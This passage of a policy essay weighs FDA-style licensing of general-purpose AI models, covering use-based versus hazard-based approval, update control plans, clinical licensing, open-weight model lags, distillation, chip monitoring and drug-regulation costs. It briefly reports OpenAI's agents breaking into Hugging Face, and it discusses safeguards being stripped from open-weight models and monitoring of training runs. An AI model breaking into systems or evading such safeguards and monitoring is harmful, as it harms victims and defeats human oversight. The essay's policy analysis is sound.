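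Suppose a model does 1 unit of net good each time someone uses it for office work, and 5 units of net harm each time someone relies on it for medical advice without a doctor. If 10% of its uses are medical and the rest are office work, the average use does 0.4 units of good. If 20% are medical, the average use does 0.2 units of harm. The right decision changes even though the model and its test scores stay the same. A regulator would have to predict the mix of uses before release, and the mix would keep shifting afterwards.

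"Effective" is just as hard to define. A model might write excellent code and give poor legal advice, and no single trial could cover both. People also use models for tasks they weren't designed for. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* tested general-purpose models on retinal photographs without adapting them to the task. It warns that the results may not apply to other areas of medicine, and that the models would probably do worse in a working clinic.

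### How drug law copes with unlisted uses

Drug approval doesn't limit a drug to its approved uses either. Doctors often prescribe drugs "off-label", for purposes the FDA hasn't approved. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to prevent pregnancy during treatment. Doctors soon prescribed it widely for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, but the FDA didn't add that use to the label until 2006.

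The FDA can tolerate doctors prescribing drugs for unapproved uses because there are other safeguards. A doctor knows the patient's history and risks a lawsuit or the loss of a medical license. The label gives doses and known dangers, many of which apply to any use. The company can't advertise the unapproved use, and patients can sue it for hiding a risk. Carpenter and Ezell consider prescribers' professional standards and the threat of lawsuits essential to the drug system, and note that similar institutions for AI are still at an early stage.

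Most people who use a chatbot have no equivalent of a prescriber. The closest parallel is a doctor who consults a chatbot. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* says that a developer in Britain that claims its product can be used in a medical setting would probably have to register it as a medical device. Most developers of large language models make no such claim. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, tells them to use their professional judgment. A doctor's use of a chatbot looks like off-label use, except that no regulator has approved the product for any medical purpose.

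The developer of a general-purpose model can therefore easily avoid a law based on intended use by not stating one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes the same weakness in European device law, where the manufacturer's stated purpose is decisive even though a system's real influence depends on how doctors behave. American policy may be moving the other way. *New FDA policies could limit the full value of AI in medicine*, from the think tank AEI, warns that the FDA may automatically class some advanced clinical tools as devices, whatever their intended use. AEI says this creates uncertainty, but it would at least stop developers from avoiding review with a disclaimer.

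### What counts as a new model?

A regulator also has to decide what its approval covers. Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, which lets the FDA combine evidence from thousands of patients. Carpenter and Ezell point out that combining evidence is harder when companies run many different versions of a model, because an accident with one version may reveal little about the others.

Suppose a regulator has approved Osprey as a general office assistant. Five changes follow:

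- A hospital supplier fine-tunes Osprey, which means training it further, on patient records so that it can suggest diagnoses.
- An office customer connects Osprey to a tool that runs programs on live computer networks, which makes it much better at hacking.
- A counseling app gives Osprey a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message, telling it to act as a therapist for teenagers.
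- The developer releases a monthly update that corrects some mistakes but makes Osprey more willing to answer dangerous chemistry questions.
- The developer trains a near-copy from scratch, using the same design and data, and it behaves almost exactly like the original.

The table shows which changes would need new approval under four possible rules.

| Change | New training run above the compute threshold | Any change to the parameters | New purpose or new kind of user | Worse result on a test for a listed hazard |
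|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for diagnosis | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network tool | No | No | No | Yes |
| Therapist prompt | No | No | Yes | No |
| Monthly update | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Near-copy | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The compute threshold covers only the near-copy, which adds almost no danger. A rule about parameters covers every monthly correction but misses the network tool, because connecting a tool doesn't change the model. Rules about purpose and hazards would together cover the four changes that matter. They would exempt the near-copy, though someone would have to test it first to know it was safe to ignore.

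The hazard rule also depends on someone repeating the tests. The developer can do that for its own updates, but other companies made three of these five changes, and the office customer may not realize that its new tool calls for a retest. The regulator could require the developer to test Osprey with the most powerful tools customers are likely to connect, and to forbid others in its terms of use. Carpenter and Ezell mention research on models that resist harmful fine-tuning, but say it is unclear how much this will help. Such resistance would not address the risks from new tools or prompts.

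### Approving a model against named hazards

A regulator could approve a model that has no defined use based on what it can't do. The regulator would check, for instance, whether Osprey gives people substantial help in making a biological weapon. Sam Altman's proposed tests for dangerous capabilities and the 2024 Senate bill both took this approach. The result doesn't depend on whether the developer sells Osprey as a tutor or an office assistant. The check also covers use by terrorists, who wouldn't declare their intended use.

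Crash tests show how to test a product with countless uses. Testers choose a few kinds of crash that would kill people on any journey, so they don't need to list the journeys a car will make. This is one reply to critics who object that safety tests work best when they imitate real use, as crash tests imitate common accidents.

Under approval by hazard, however, a model's medical value wouldn't count in its favor, as under the 2024 bill. The regulator would also overlook ordinary harms, such as Osprey's wrong diagnoses or bad advice to a depressed teenager, and someone would have to keep the list of hazards up to date. These are good reasons to limit this kind of approval to a few catastrophic harms, where the regulator can more easily defend refusing a useful model.

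### Licensing each high-risk use

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson would regulate applications instead of models. In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, they point out that the United States has never had a regulator for general-purpose technologies such as software or computers. The dangers of AI in policing have little in common with its dangers in music, and dozens of agencies already understand the separate fields. A single agency with power over every use of AI would need expertise in the whole economy and become "a shadow legislator".

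This is a convincing argument against asking one agency to judge how well Osprey practices medicine, drives and collects debts. It also fits the evidence that use-based review can work for narrow tools. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026. But Thierer and Chilson don't want a license for every application. They would first ask whether markets, professional norms or existing rules already deal with the risk, and only then fill the gaps.

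The argument for regulating uses rather than models is weaker for deliberate misuse. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack won't apply to the relevant agency for a license. And whether a model can help design a pathogen is much the same question in every industry, so it makes sense for one expert body to answer it. Whether to regulate models or uses therefore depends on the harm. In a 2026 interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, health policy researcher Alon Bergman argued that for medical AI, by contrast, federal review of frontier models happens at the wrong level, because the clinical risk arises where a hospital or clinic uses the model.

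### Licensing the developer

Licensing the company instead of the model would avoid the need to define a use. Inspectors would check the developer's security, testing procedures and incident reports, and the developer could then release models and updates without seeking approval each time. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework and a 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham both lean toward this approach. The bill would license dominant technology platforms, including providers of generative AI, and require their executives to certify compliance every year.

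A developer license is the easiest kind to reconcile with frequent updates, but it provides the least information about any particular model. It also wouldn't cover the hospital supplier, the office customer or the counseling app unless they needed licenses too, and a law that licensed everyone who writes a system prompt would cover a large share of the economy. A developer license would work better as a condition for the other kinds of approval. For example, a regulator could refuse to trust test results from a company that had lost its license for hiding earlier ones.

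### Approving changes in advance

Thierer and Chilson also argue that many formal assessments would be obsolete before they were finished, because companies update AI systems weekly or even daily. If each of Osprey's monthly updates needed a 90-day review, the developer would have about three newer versions ready by the time the regulator approved one.

Medical device regulators have had this problem for years. AEGIS explains that manufacturers generally lock an AI device once the FDA has authorized it. In Europe, an update can trigger a whole new assessment, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost often leads companies to sell a version that never changes. Such a device may become less accurate as patients and medical practice change.

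The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The agency proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper and issued final guidance in 2024, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, lists the plan's three required parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them with acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

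*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the use of a plan for updating Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA had authorized the plan with the original device, and the maker retrained the software under it. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test. The maker also had to check that the new version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

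Osprey's developer could file a similar plan for its monthly updates. The developer would repeat the hazard tests for each update and release it only if every score stayed within an agreed limit. That limit should be set relative to the version the regulator approved, as Fibresolve's main targets were. If the limit instead let each update be 1 percentage point more likely than the last to answer dangerous chemistry questions, twelve updates could add 12 points in a year.

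These plans cover only changes that the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that makers of innovative AI often can't foresee them. Fibresolve also has only one job, so two numbers describe most of what matters about an update, whereas Osprey has thousands of jobs. A change plan could show that an update hadn't made Osprey more dangerous on the listed hazards, but not that the update was safe for every customer.

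### Licensing clinical AI like a doctor

Medicine also licenses practitioners to do open-ended work. A medical board checks a doctor's training, limits what she may do and can discipline her later, without approving each thing she might say to a patient. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes this approach for generative AI, because the FDA's device rules were designed for narrow tasks and these models work across many.

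Penn LDI describes how a model could be licensed much as doctors are. The model would first take the equivalent of national board exams and then complete a supervised "residency" at an accredited health system. Its license would state which tasks it could perform, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital could set tighter limits or switch the model off. The model would take updated tests every year, and a digital licensing board could require corrections or revoke its license. The supervising clinician and hospital would be liable for mistakes in riskier work, while the developer would become liable as the model gained independence.

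Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more specific version in April 2026. Bergman gives the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. An AI model would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, then treat a set number of patients while doctors reviewed its cases. It might then get a license to take medical histories and recommend next steps at that clinic, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The license would expire after a year or two.

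The two plans may license different things. The Bressman proposal would license the base model and specify its scope of practice, according to *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* (Trang, 2025). Bergman and his colleagues would license a model for a defined scope in a particular setting. The narrower license deals better with the hospital supplier's altered version of Osprey, because a good record for the base model wouldn't count as proof that the altered version was safe. However, it would require many more licenses.

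Both plans solve the missing-indication problem by giving the model something like an indication. It has a stated job and a stated group of patients, and its evidence comes from doing that job. The comparison with human doctors has limits, though. A person who passes a medical exam almost certainly has common sense, so the exam doesn't need to test for it, but a model with the same score may lack it. A flawed update could also cause the same mistake in every clinic at once, while a doctor's bad habit harms only her own patients. If the model is updated monthly, a yearly exam could leave eleven versions untested.

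Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) raise similar doubts in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside the Bressman article. They call the proposal "a clever thought experiment" and like its flexibility, but think some central regulator would still have to check a model's specific dangers before use. They also doubt that liability will be easy to settle, and aren't sure that bodies like medical boards could acquire the necessary expertise in AI.

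Supervision may also become a weak point. Emanuel expects medical AI to outperform clinicians, and Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports Emanuel's view that a human in the loop could make results worse as models become more accurate. If he is right, a license that always required a doctor's approval would eventually harm patients. This is a reason to relax supervision as evidence accumulates, which both plans could allow.

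Some states are already moving to license AI for medical care. Utah began a 12-month pilot in January 2026 that lets software from a company called Doctronic prescribe without a doctor. In April it approved a second, narrower pilot for psychiatric medication, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. The same article reports that lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa have advanced bills to license autonomous AI providers. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would sort licenses by whether the AI only informs or acts on its own, and by how serious the patient's condition is.

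Bressman himself calls Utah's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), and he has urged states to write clear standards rather than let developers set the terms. Utah's legal position is also uncertain. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by the University of Illinois News Bureau, says a state waiver doesn't automatically make unproven medical technology lawful under federal law.

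### Which answers survive

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* argues that licensing may be infeasible. Licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear standards for judging models before release, which would take months or years to create. The FDA's standards took decades, so the time alone isn't a decisive objection. The harder problem is that nobody knows what a standard for a product with no particular task would contain, or how large an update must be before the developer has to reapply.

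Those objections rule out a license that declares a general-purpose model safe and effective. They are much weaker against a limited finding that Osprey, with the tools its users are likely to connect, doesn't substantially help anyone cause any of a few specific catastrophic harms. The regulator could define that standard without expertise in the whole economy, and a change plan could list which updates require a new decision.

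Separate licenses for high-risk uses could then cover cases such as the hospital supplier's diagnostic version. Practitioner-style licensing looks like the best form for medicine, which already has exams, supervisors and disciplinary boards. It might suit law or accounting for the same reason, but most chatbot use falls outside any profession.

The counseling app could still go unreviewed, because its prompt doesn't make Osprey better at building weapons and a legislature may not have listed therapy for teenagers as a high-risk use. If the product were a drug, a doctor would decide whether to prescribe it to a teenager. The app might have no such check, and the regulator might learn about it only from incident reports or a lawsuit, after some users had been harmed.

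## Would capabilities spread before the phases were finished?

Testing a model for hazards before licensing it protects people only while no equally dangerous model is available outside the licensing system. Suppose a developer's model is halfway through its phases when a foreign company publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Criminals can download the foreign model, and the law is delaying only the developer that obeyed it. This objection is stronger the faster rivals catch up and the longer the phases last.

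### How far behind the rivals are

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025.

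That test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in just 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. Requiring a strictly higher score would lengthen the lag to six months. Epoch adds that its method may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

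In spring 2026, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind American models than its developer's figures suggested. By those figures, it was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, which were chosen in advance and partly private, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. A LessWrong analysis, *how far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap if testers run the open models through hosting companies that degrade them.

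For licensing, the lag in dangerous abilities matters more than the average lag. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also put the model four months behind on hacking, and six months behind overall.

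The gap in hacking ability may have widened a little since. In October, Barry reported a gap of 6-7 months for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). But Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the change may not be real.

The newest general estimate of the lag is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 3, 2026) found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, while Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. According to a HeadTopics summary in Japanese, Raschka used one fixed version of a popular index so that scores from different years would be comparable. A month earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months. It cited a newer index on which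 Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months on average; 6 by a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, some private tests | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
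| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, one fixed index | 93 days |

None of these sources measures a lag for help with biological weapons, probably the hazard a regulator would most want to know about.

A single figure for the lag can also hide differences between tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most capable closed models turned about 20 of the flaws into attacks that could run any code, while Kimi K3 did so with none. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten, which only four publicly released closed models had done in earlier tests. In July, it might therefore have been a good substitute for a frontier model for attacking a poorly defended target,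 but it wasn't one for breaking into a modern browser.

Closed developers overtake one another faster than open-weight developers catch up. In the scores Epoch published in May, the top place on its index changed hands six times between August 2025 and April 2026. The leading models held it for 14 to 103 days, with a median of about five weeks, and their margins were often smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. All of these models came from OpenAI or Google, so an American license would have covered them. This turnover is better evidence of pressure to release quickly than of models spreading beyond the law's reach.

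### A worked timeline

Suppose Osprey's developer finishes training on day 0. The law requires two 60-day phases of limited release and then a 30-day review, so the public gets Osprey on day 150 at the earliest. If an unregulated rival releases a matching model around day 120, four months after Osprey's training ends, the public gets that model about a month before Osprey can receive general approval.

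If a single 30-day review replaced the phases, Osprey would reach the public on day 30, about 90 days ahead of the rival. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed 30 days as the upper limit for a review in July 2026, according to TechCentral. The table repeats the calculation with other lags from the measurements above, counting 30 days to a month.

| If the rival's lag is | Rival arrives, compared with approval on day 150 | Rival arrives, compared with approval on day 30 |
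|---|---|---|
| 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability) | 57 days before | 63 days after |
| 120 days (Epoch's average) | 30 days before | 90 days after |
| 195 days (GLM-5.3, hacking) | 45 days after | 165 days after |
| 240 days (DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tests) | 90 days after | 210 days after |

These results depend heavily on the timeline's starting point. The published lags run from one model's release to another's, but the timeline starts at the end of training, and developers normally spend some time on tests before release. If Osprey's developer would have spent 60 days on tests without the license, a rival that usually trails its releases by 120 days would release its model on day 180, a month after Osprey's approval rather than a month before. The license would also have added only 90 days to the developer's own schedule.

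The rival may also need access to Osprey to catch up. If it learns by copying Osprey's answers, it can't start properly until it has that access. A rival that needs 120 days of public access wouldn't catch up until day 270, though one that got access through a limited-release customer would catch up sooner.

The delay still helps if a rival releases early. In the worst row of the table, the dangerous ability reaches the public on day 93 instead of day 0, so only the last 57 days of the gate give no protection against abilities that the two models share. Those days could do some harm, because people who would have used Osprey with its safeguards might switch to a downloadable model without any.

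### Catching up with less computation

*Certified Safe* cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the necessary computation every eight months. At that rate, a rival that began training 150 days after Osprey would need about 65% of Osprey's computation to match it. If the halving took only four months, the rival would need about 43%. So better algorithms alone don't let many more companies build a model like Osprey during a single set of phases. They matter more when the regulator refuses a model outright. Two years after a refusal, a rival would need an eighth of the computation at the slower rate and one sixty-fourth at the faster one.

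Some rivals have caught up using much less computation than either rate implies. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on Epoch's index to GPT-5's 150. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train it, about an eleventh as many. At the eight-month rate, Moonshot would have needed around 60% as many as OpenAI.

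Part of the difference may come from copying or from tuning to benchmarks, and Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. But the gap between 60% and 9% is too wide for legislators to base a law on any one rate of progress. Both Senate bills would apply only above 10²⁶ operations, about 17 times the estimate for Kimi K2.5, so neither would have covered that model even if American law had applied to Moonshot.

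Running a capable model gets easier too. Epoch AI found in a 2025 analysis, listed on its *Open-weight models* page, that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. A regulator watching data centers could not find people who run these models on their own computers.

### Rivals that the law doesn't reach

Foreign developers are the most obvious gap in a national licensing system. The FDA could protect most Americans from thalidomide because somebody had to carry the pills across a border, but anyone with an internet connection can download a foreign model's published weights. Carpenter and Ezell add that countries with laxer rules might attract laboratories and data centers, and that some governments may sponsor their own developers.

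Hassabis wants his tests to apply to every frontier model, open or closed, from any country. TechCentral points out that he doesn't explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers to submit their models. The usual threat of refusing them access to the US market has little force against a company that gives its model away. Some of these companies also reject the premise. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technical barriers.

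Theft would cut the lag to almost nothing. A thief who copied Osprey's weights on day 1 would have the model 149 days before the public did. Only the security rules for data centers would help prevent such a theft, however long the review lasted.

Copying from a model's outputs is slower and harder to stop. In this method, called distillation, the copier sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the replies. Many people think Chinese developers have made much of their progress this way, according to Tom's Hardware, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. Developers of closed models have responded by hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning, and in October Anthropic described stronger defenses of its own.

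Distillation may not pass on every ability equally. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was weak at hacking. One plausible reason is that closed models often refuse to help with attacks, which leaves developers who copy them with few good examples to train on. If so, safeguards on a licensed model would slow the spread of the abilities the license is meant to control. Limiting Osprey to known customers for 120 days would also make it easier to notice one sending millions of suspicious questions.

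Requiring a licence only for release would also let a domestic developer's own staff use Osprey from day 0. If they used it to help build the next model, long phases would widen the gap between what the company has and what outsiders have seen. The rules would therefore need to make developers start reporting when training ends.

### What chip and data center monitoring could detect

A rough calculation supports Carpenter and Ezell's suggestion that an unreported frontier run would be conspicuous, at least for the largest runs. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a developer would have to run about 32,000 of them for three months to reach 10²⁶ operations. Few data centers can supply that many chips, and the electricity use alone would attract attention.

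The same calculation gives about 1,900 chips for a model like Kimi K2.5. A developer could hide those among a large data center's ordinary work or spread them over several sites. Fine-tuning a downloaded model takes even fewer. Monitoring would also reveal little about internal use, since a company that answers millions of customers' questions a day can run a few more copies for its own engineers without outsiders noticing. Monitoring is therefore a good way to enforce a license on the first developer to reach a new level of capability, but it would do little to stop those that follow.

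But control over chips can slow the followers. In autumn 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on how Asian data centers rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reports, citing Reuters, that Z.ai then pushed back its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek is trying to switch to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, so US controls may not slow Chinese developers for long.

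### Using the delay to prepare

Supporters of phases can answer that a delay is useful even if rivals then catch up. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Phases could make this time more useful if the first users were the people who maintain browsers, hospitals' computers and power grids. In the timeline with a 120-day lag, they would have four months with Osprey before either Osprey or its rival reached everyone, compared with one month under a 30-day review.

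This reply is strong for software flaws that defenders can find and fix quickly, but weaker where fixes are slow to reach users. In October 2026 Epoch's researchers reported that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack flaws in the Firefox browser from security fixes that its makers had published but not yet delivered to users. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers who already have an open-weight model exploit the flaw before users receive the fix, and a longer phase for Osprey would not prevent this.

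The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a related dispute over a claim by Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A critic quoted in the article calls the claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and hospitals can't adapt that fast. Both points favor giving hospitals and their suppliers the early access, since they need the most time.

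For biological weapons, four months would be enough time to screen more orders for synthetic DNA, but hardly enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. If a model gives substantial help with a pandemic weapon, the regulator would need to keep refusing to license it, and the spread of equivalent models would be a much more serious problem.

### Bringing open-weight releases under the license

A law that covered only closed models would leave them competing with unregulated open-weight models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework of 2026 has this gap. Yet closed models are the ones that a developer can still monitor, correct or withdraw. Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

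If licensing covered open-weight releases, it would apply to American models such as Amazon's Ergo. It might also give the public some licensed alternatives. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that American developers publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once these pass independent risk evaluations. In return, the developers would get antitrust protection when they cooperate on security. The proposal is mainly meant to help the United States compete with China, but the evaluation would work as a gate before release.

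Chinese models would still be available, including through several American cloud companies. Congress could forbid all such companies to offer unlicensed models above some level of capability. That would considerably reduce ordinary business use but do much less to stop attackers, who can run the weights themselves at little cost. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

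### Whether other countries would follow

Europe's drug rules moved toward the stricter American standard, although critics often assume that strict rules in one country drive firms toward countries with looser ones. Carpenter and Ezell recount that European countries had long accepted cheaper trials that measured fewer benefits and risks, let companies summarize their data instead of reporting all of it, and approved drugs more easily. Many observers now consider Europe's rules stricter than America's.

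Something similar has begun with AI testing. After Britain set up its institute, the United States, Japan and Canada created their own. British and American testers published joint findings on Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The testers had no power to delay the release, but they showed that officials can examine a foreign model before it can no longer be recalled.

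The history of drug regulation gives some reason to hope that other countries would adopt similar rules, but much less reason to expect them to do so quickly. A European drug company that wanted to reach American patients had to satisfy the FDA whatever its own government required, so the FDA could wait years for other countries' rules to catch up. A developer of free open-weight models faces no such pressure. Carpenter and Ezell also argue that shared minimum rules matter far more for AI than for medicine, because the harm can spread across borders. But they worry that overly uniform rules would stop countries from learning from one another's experiments. An agreement limited to a few catastrophic hazards would still let countries experiment with the rest of their rules.

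### Shortening the phases

Each phase need not last 60 days. The regulator and developer can write the tests during training, as *Certified Safe* suggests, and start the review while the last phase is still running. Two 30-day phases with an overlapping review could finish by about day 75, before the rival in any row of the table. The regulator could also measure early warning signs in place of some final outcomes, much as drug regulators accept tumor growth in place of survival. For example, it could count attempts to bypass Osprey's safeguards instead of waiting for a successful crime.

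Adding users only partly makes up for shortening a phase. If accidents occur at random, 6,000 people over 30 days provide about as much evidence as 3,000 over 60. But some problems may take months to show up however many people join, such as a teenager's growing dependence on a counseling app or an attacker's slow search for a way around the safeguards.

The regulator could also set a maximum length for the phases and end them early if an equally capable open-weight model appears. It would first have to test that model on the same hazards, since Kimi K3 shows that a model can score well on general benchmarks and still be much weaker at hacking. Otherwise a rival could bring the phases to an early end just by announcing impressive benchmark results.

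## What would licensing cost in delay, competition and political control?

Even short phases would delay the release of some useful models and give officials power over a few very valuable companies. Critics of licensing say the FDA has shown how harmful this can be. Economists have tested that claim since the 1970s, and their results support part of it.

### New drugs after 1962

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active compounds a year in the United States between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) estimated how much of the fall was due to the 1962 amendments. His model assumed that companies develop drugs in response to demand, which he measured by prescriptions sold and spending on doctors. He fitted the model to data from 1948–62, and it predicted about 41 new drugs a year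 after 1962 if the amendments had not passed. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

Most of the missing drugs would probably have been effective. Ratings by hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after the law. Peltzman estimated that the amendments cost patients as much as a 5–10% tax on drug purchases, leaving out any effect on safety. Policymakers gave early studies of this kind an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to an old essay from the Cato Institute.

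The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's result depends on his model's prediction that the number would recover, which it never did. The model was based on only 15 annual figures.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that Peltzman attributed to the law everything his model couldn't explain. Chemists may also have been running out of easy discoveries, safety tests had become more elaborate, and thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies. They quote Stanley Lebergott, who told a Senate subcommittee that even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing", companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs.

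The study compared the United States with Britain because British companies had the same science and the same fear of another thalidomide. Britain began to review the safety of new drugs before sale in 1963 but didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced at home per $100 million of research spending, in 1963 dollars.

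| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 23.2 | 40.8 |
| 1962–66 | 5.4 | 23.2 |
| 1966–70 | 3.9 | 14.4 |
| 1970–74 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the productivity of drug research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. After allowing for the British trend, Grabowski and colleagues estimate that tighter regulation made the average new drug 1.8 to 2.3 times as expensive to develop, which accounts for more than a third of the rise in cost over the decade. They chose assumptions that should understate the effect, but they had only two years of British data from before 1962. By their admittedly crude figures, the FDA's average approval time also rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967.

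An older article from the Cato Institute reports that the FDA approved no new blood-pressure drugs between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. It partly credits new managers in the agency's heart and kidney division with clearing the backlog, which suggests that part of the delay came from poor management rather than from the law.

### What user fees bought

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for drug reviews, and in return the agency promised to decide most applications within six to ten months. MPR News' *FDA approves drugs faster than ever but relies on weaker evidence* (2020) links the fees to protests by AIDS activists, who had accused the agency of moving too slowly. The fees grew from $29 million in 1993 to $908 million in 2018, when they paid about 80% of the salaries of staff who review new drugs.

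FDA drug reviews took more than three years in 1983 and less than one in 2017, according to *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (2020). But the time from permission to start human trials to approval stayed at about eight years, because faster reviews don't shorten the trials. Extra staff would likewise shorten only the final 30-day review in Osprey's 150-day timeline, unless the regulator also shortened the two phases of limited release.

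The FDA also began to accept less evidence. At least two main trials supported 80.6% of new approvals in 1995–97, but 52.8% in 2015–17. The fees may not have caused this, since Congress and the agency also created several faster routes to approval over the same period.

Researchers disagree about whether deadlines made approved drugs less safe. Daniel Carpenter found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to turn out to have safety problems. After the FDA pointed out mistakes in his data, he published corrected figures but stood by his conclusion. In the corrected figures, 88 drugs approved near deadlines between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety flag, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that a later version of this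 research omitted obvious confounding factors and contained clear data errors.

Estimates of the fee program's net value between 1998 and 2005 also disagree, ranging from a gain of $31 billion to a loss of $201 billion, mostly because they count deaths from the painkiller Vioxx differently. The favorable estimate counts 1,349 deaths, based on voluntary reports to the FDA. Research on patients in California implies between 38,720 and 61,600. The FDA might have approved Vioxx without the fees, so the program may not have caused the loss. Still, a single wrong approval can cancel the benefit of years of faster reviews, and a wrongly approved AI model could do far more damage than Vioxx.

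### How far the drug evidence applies

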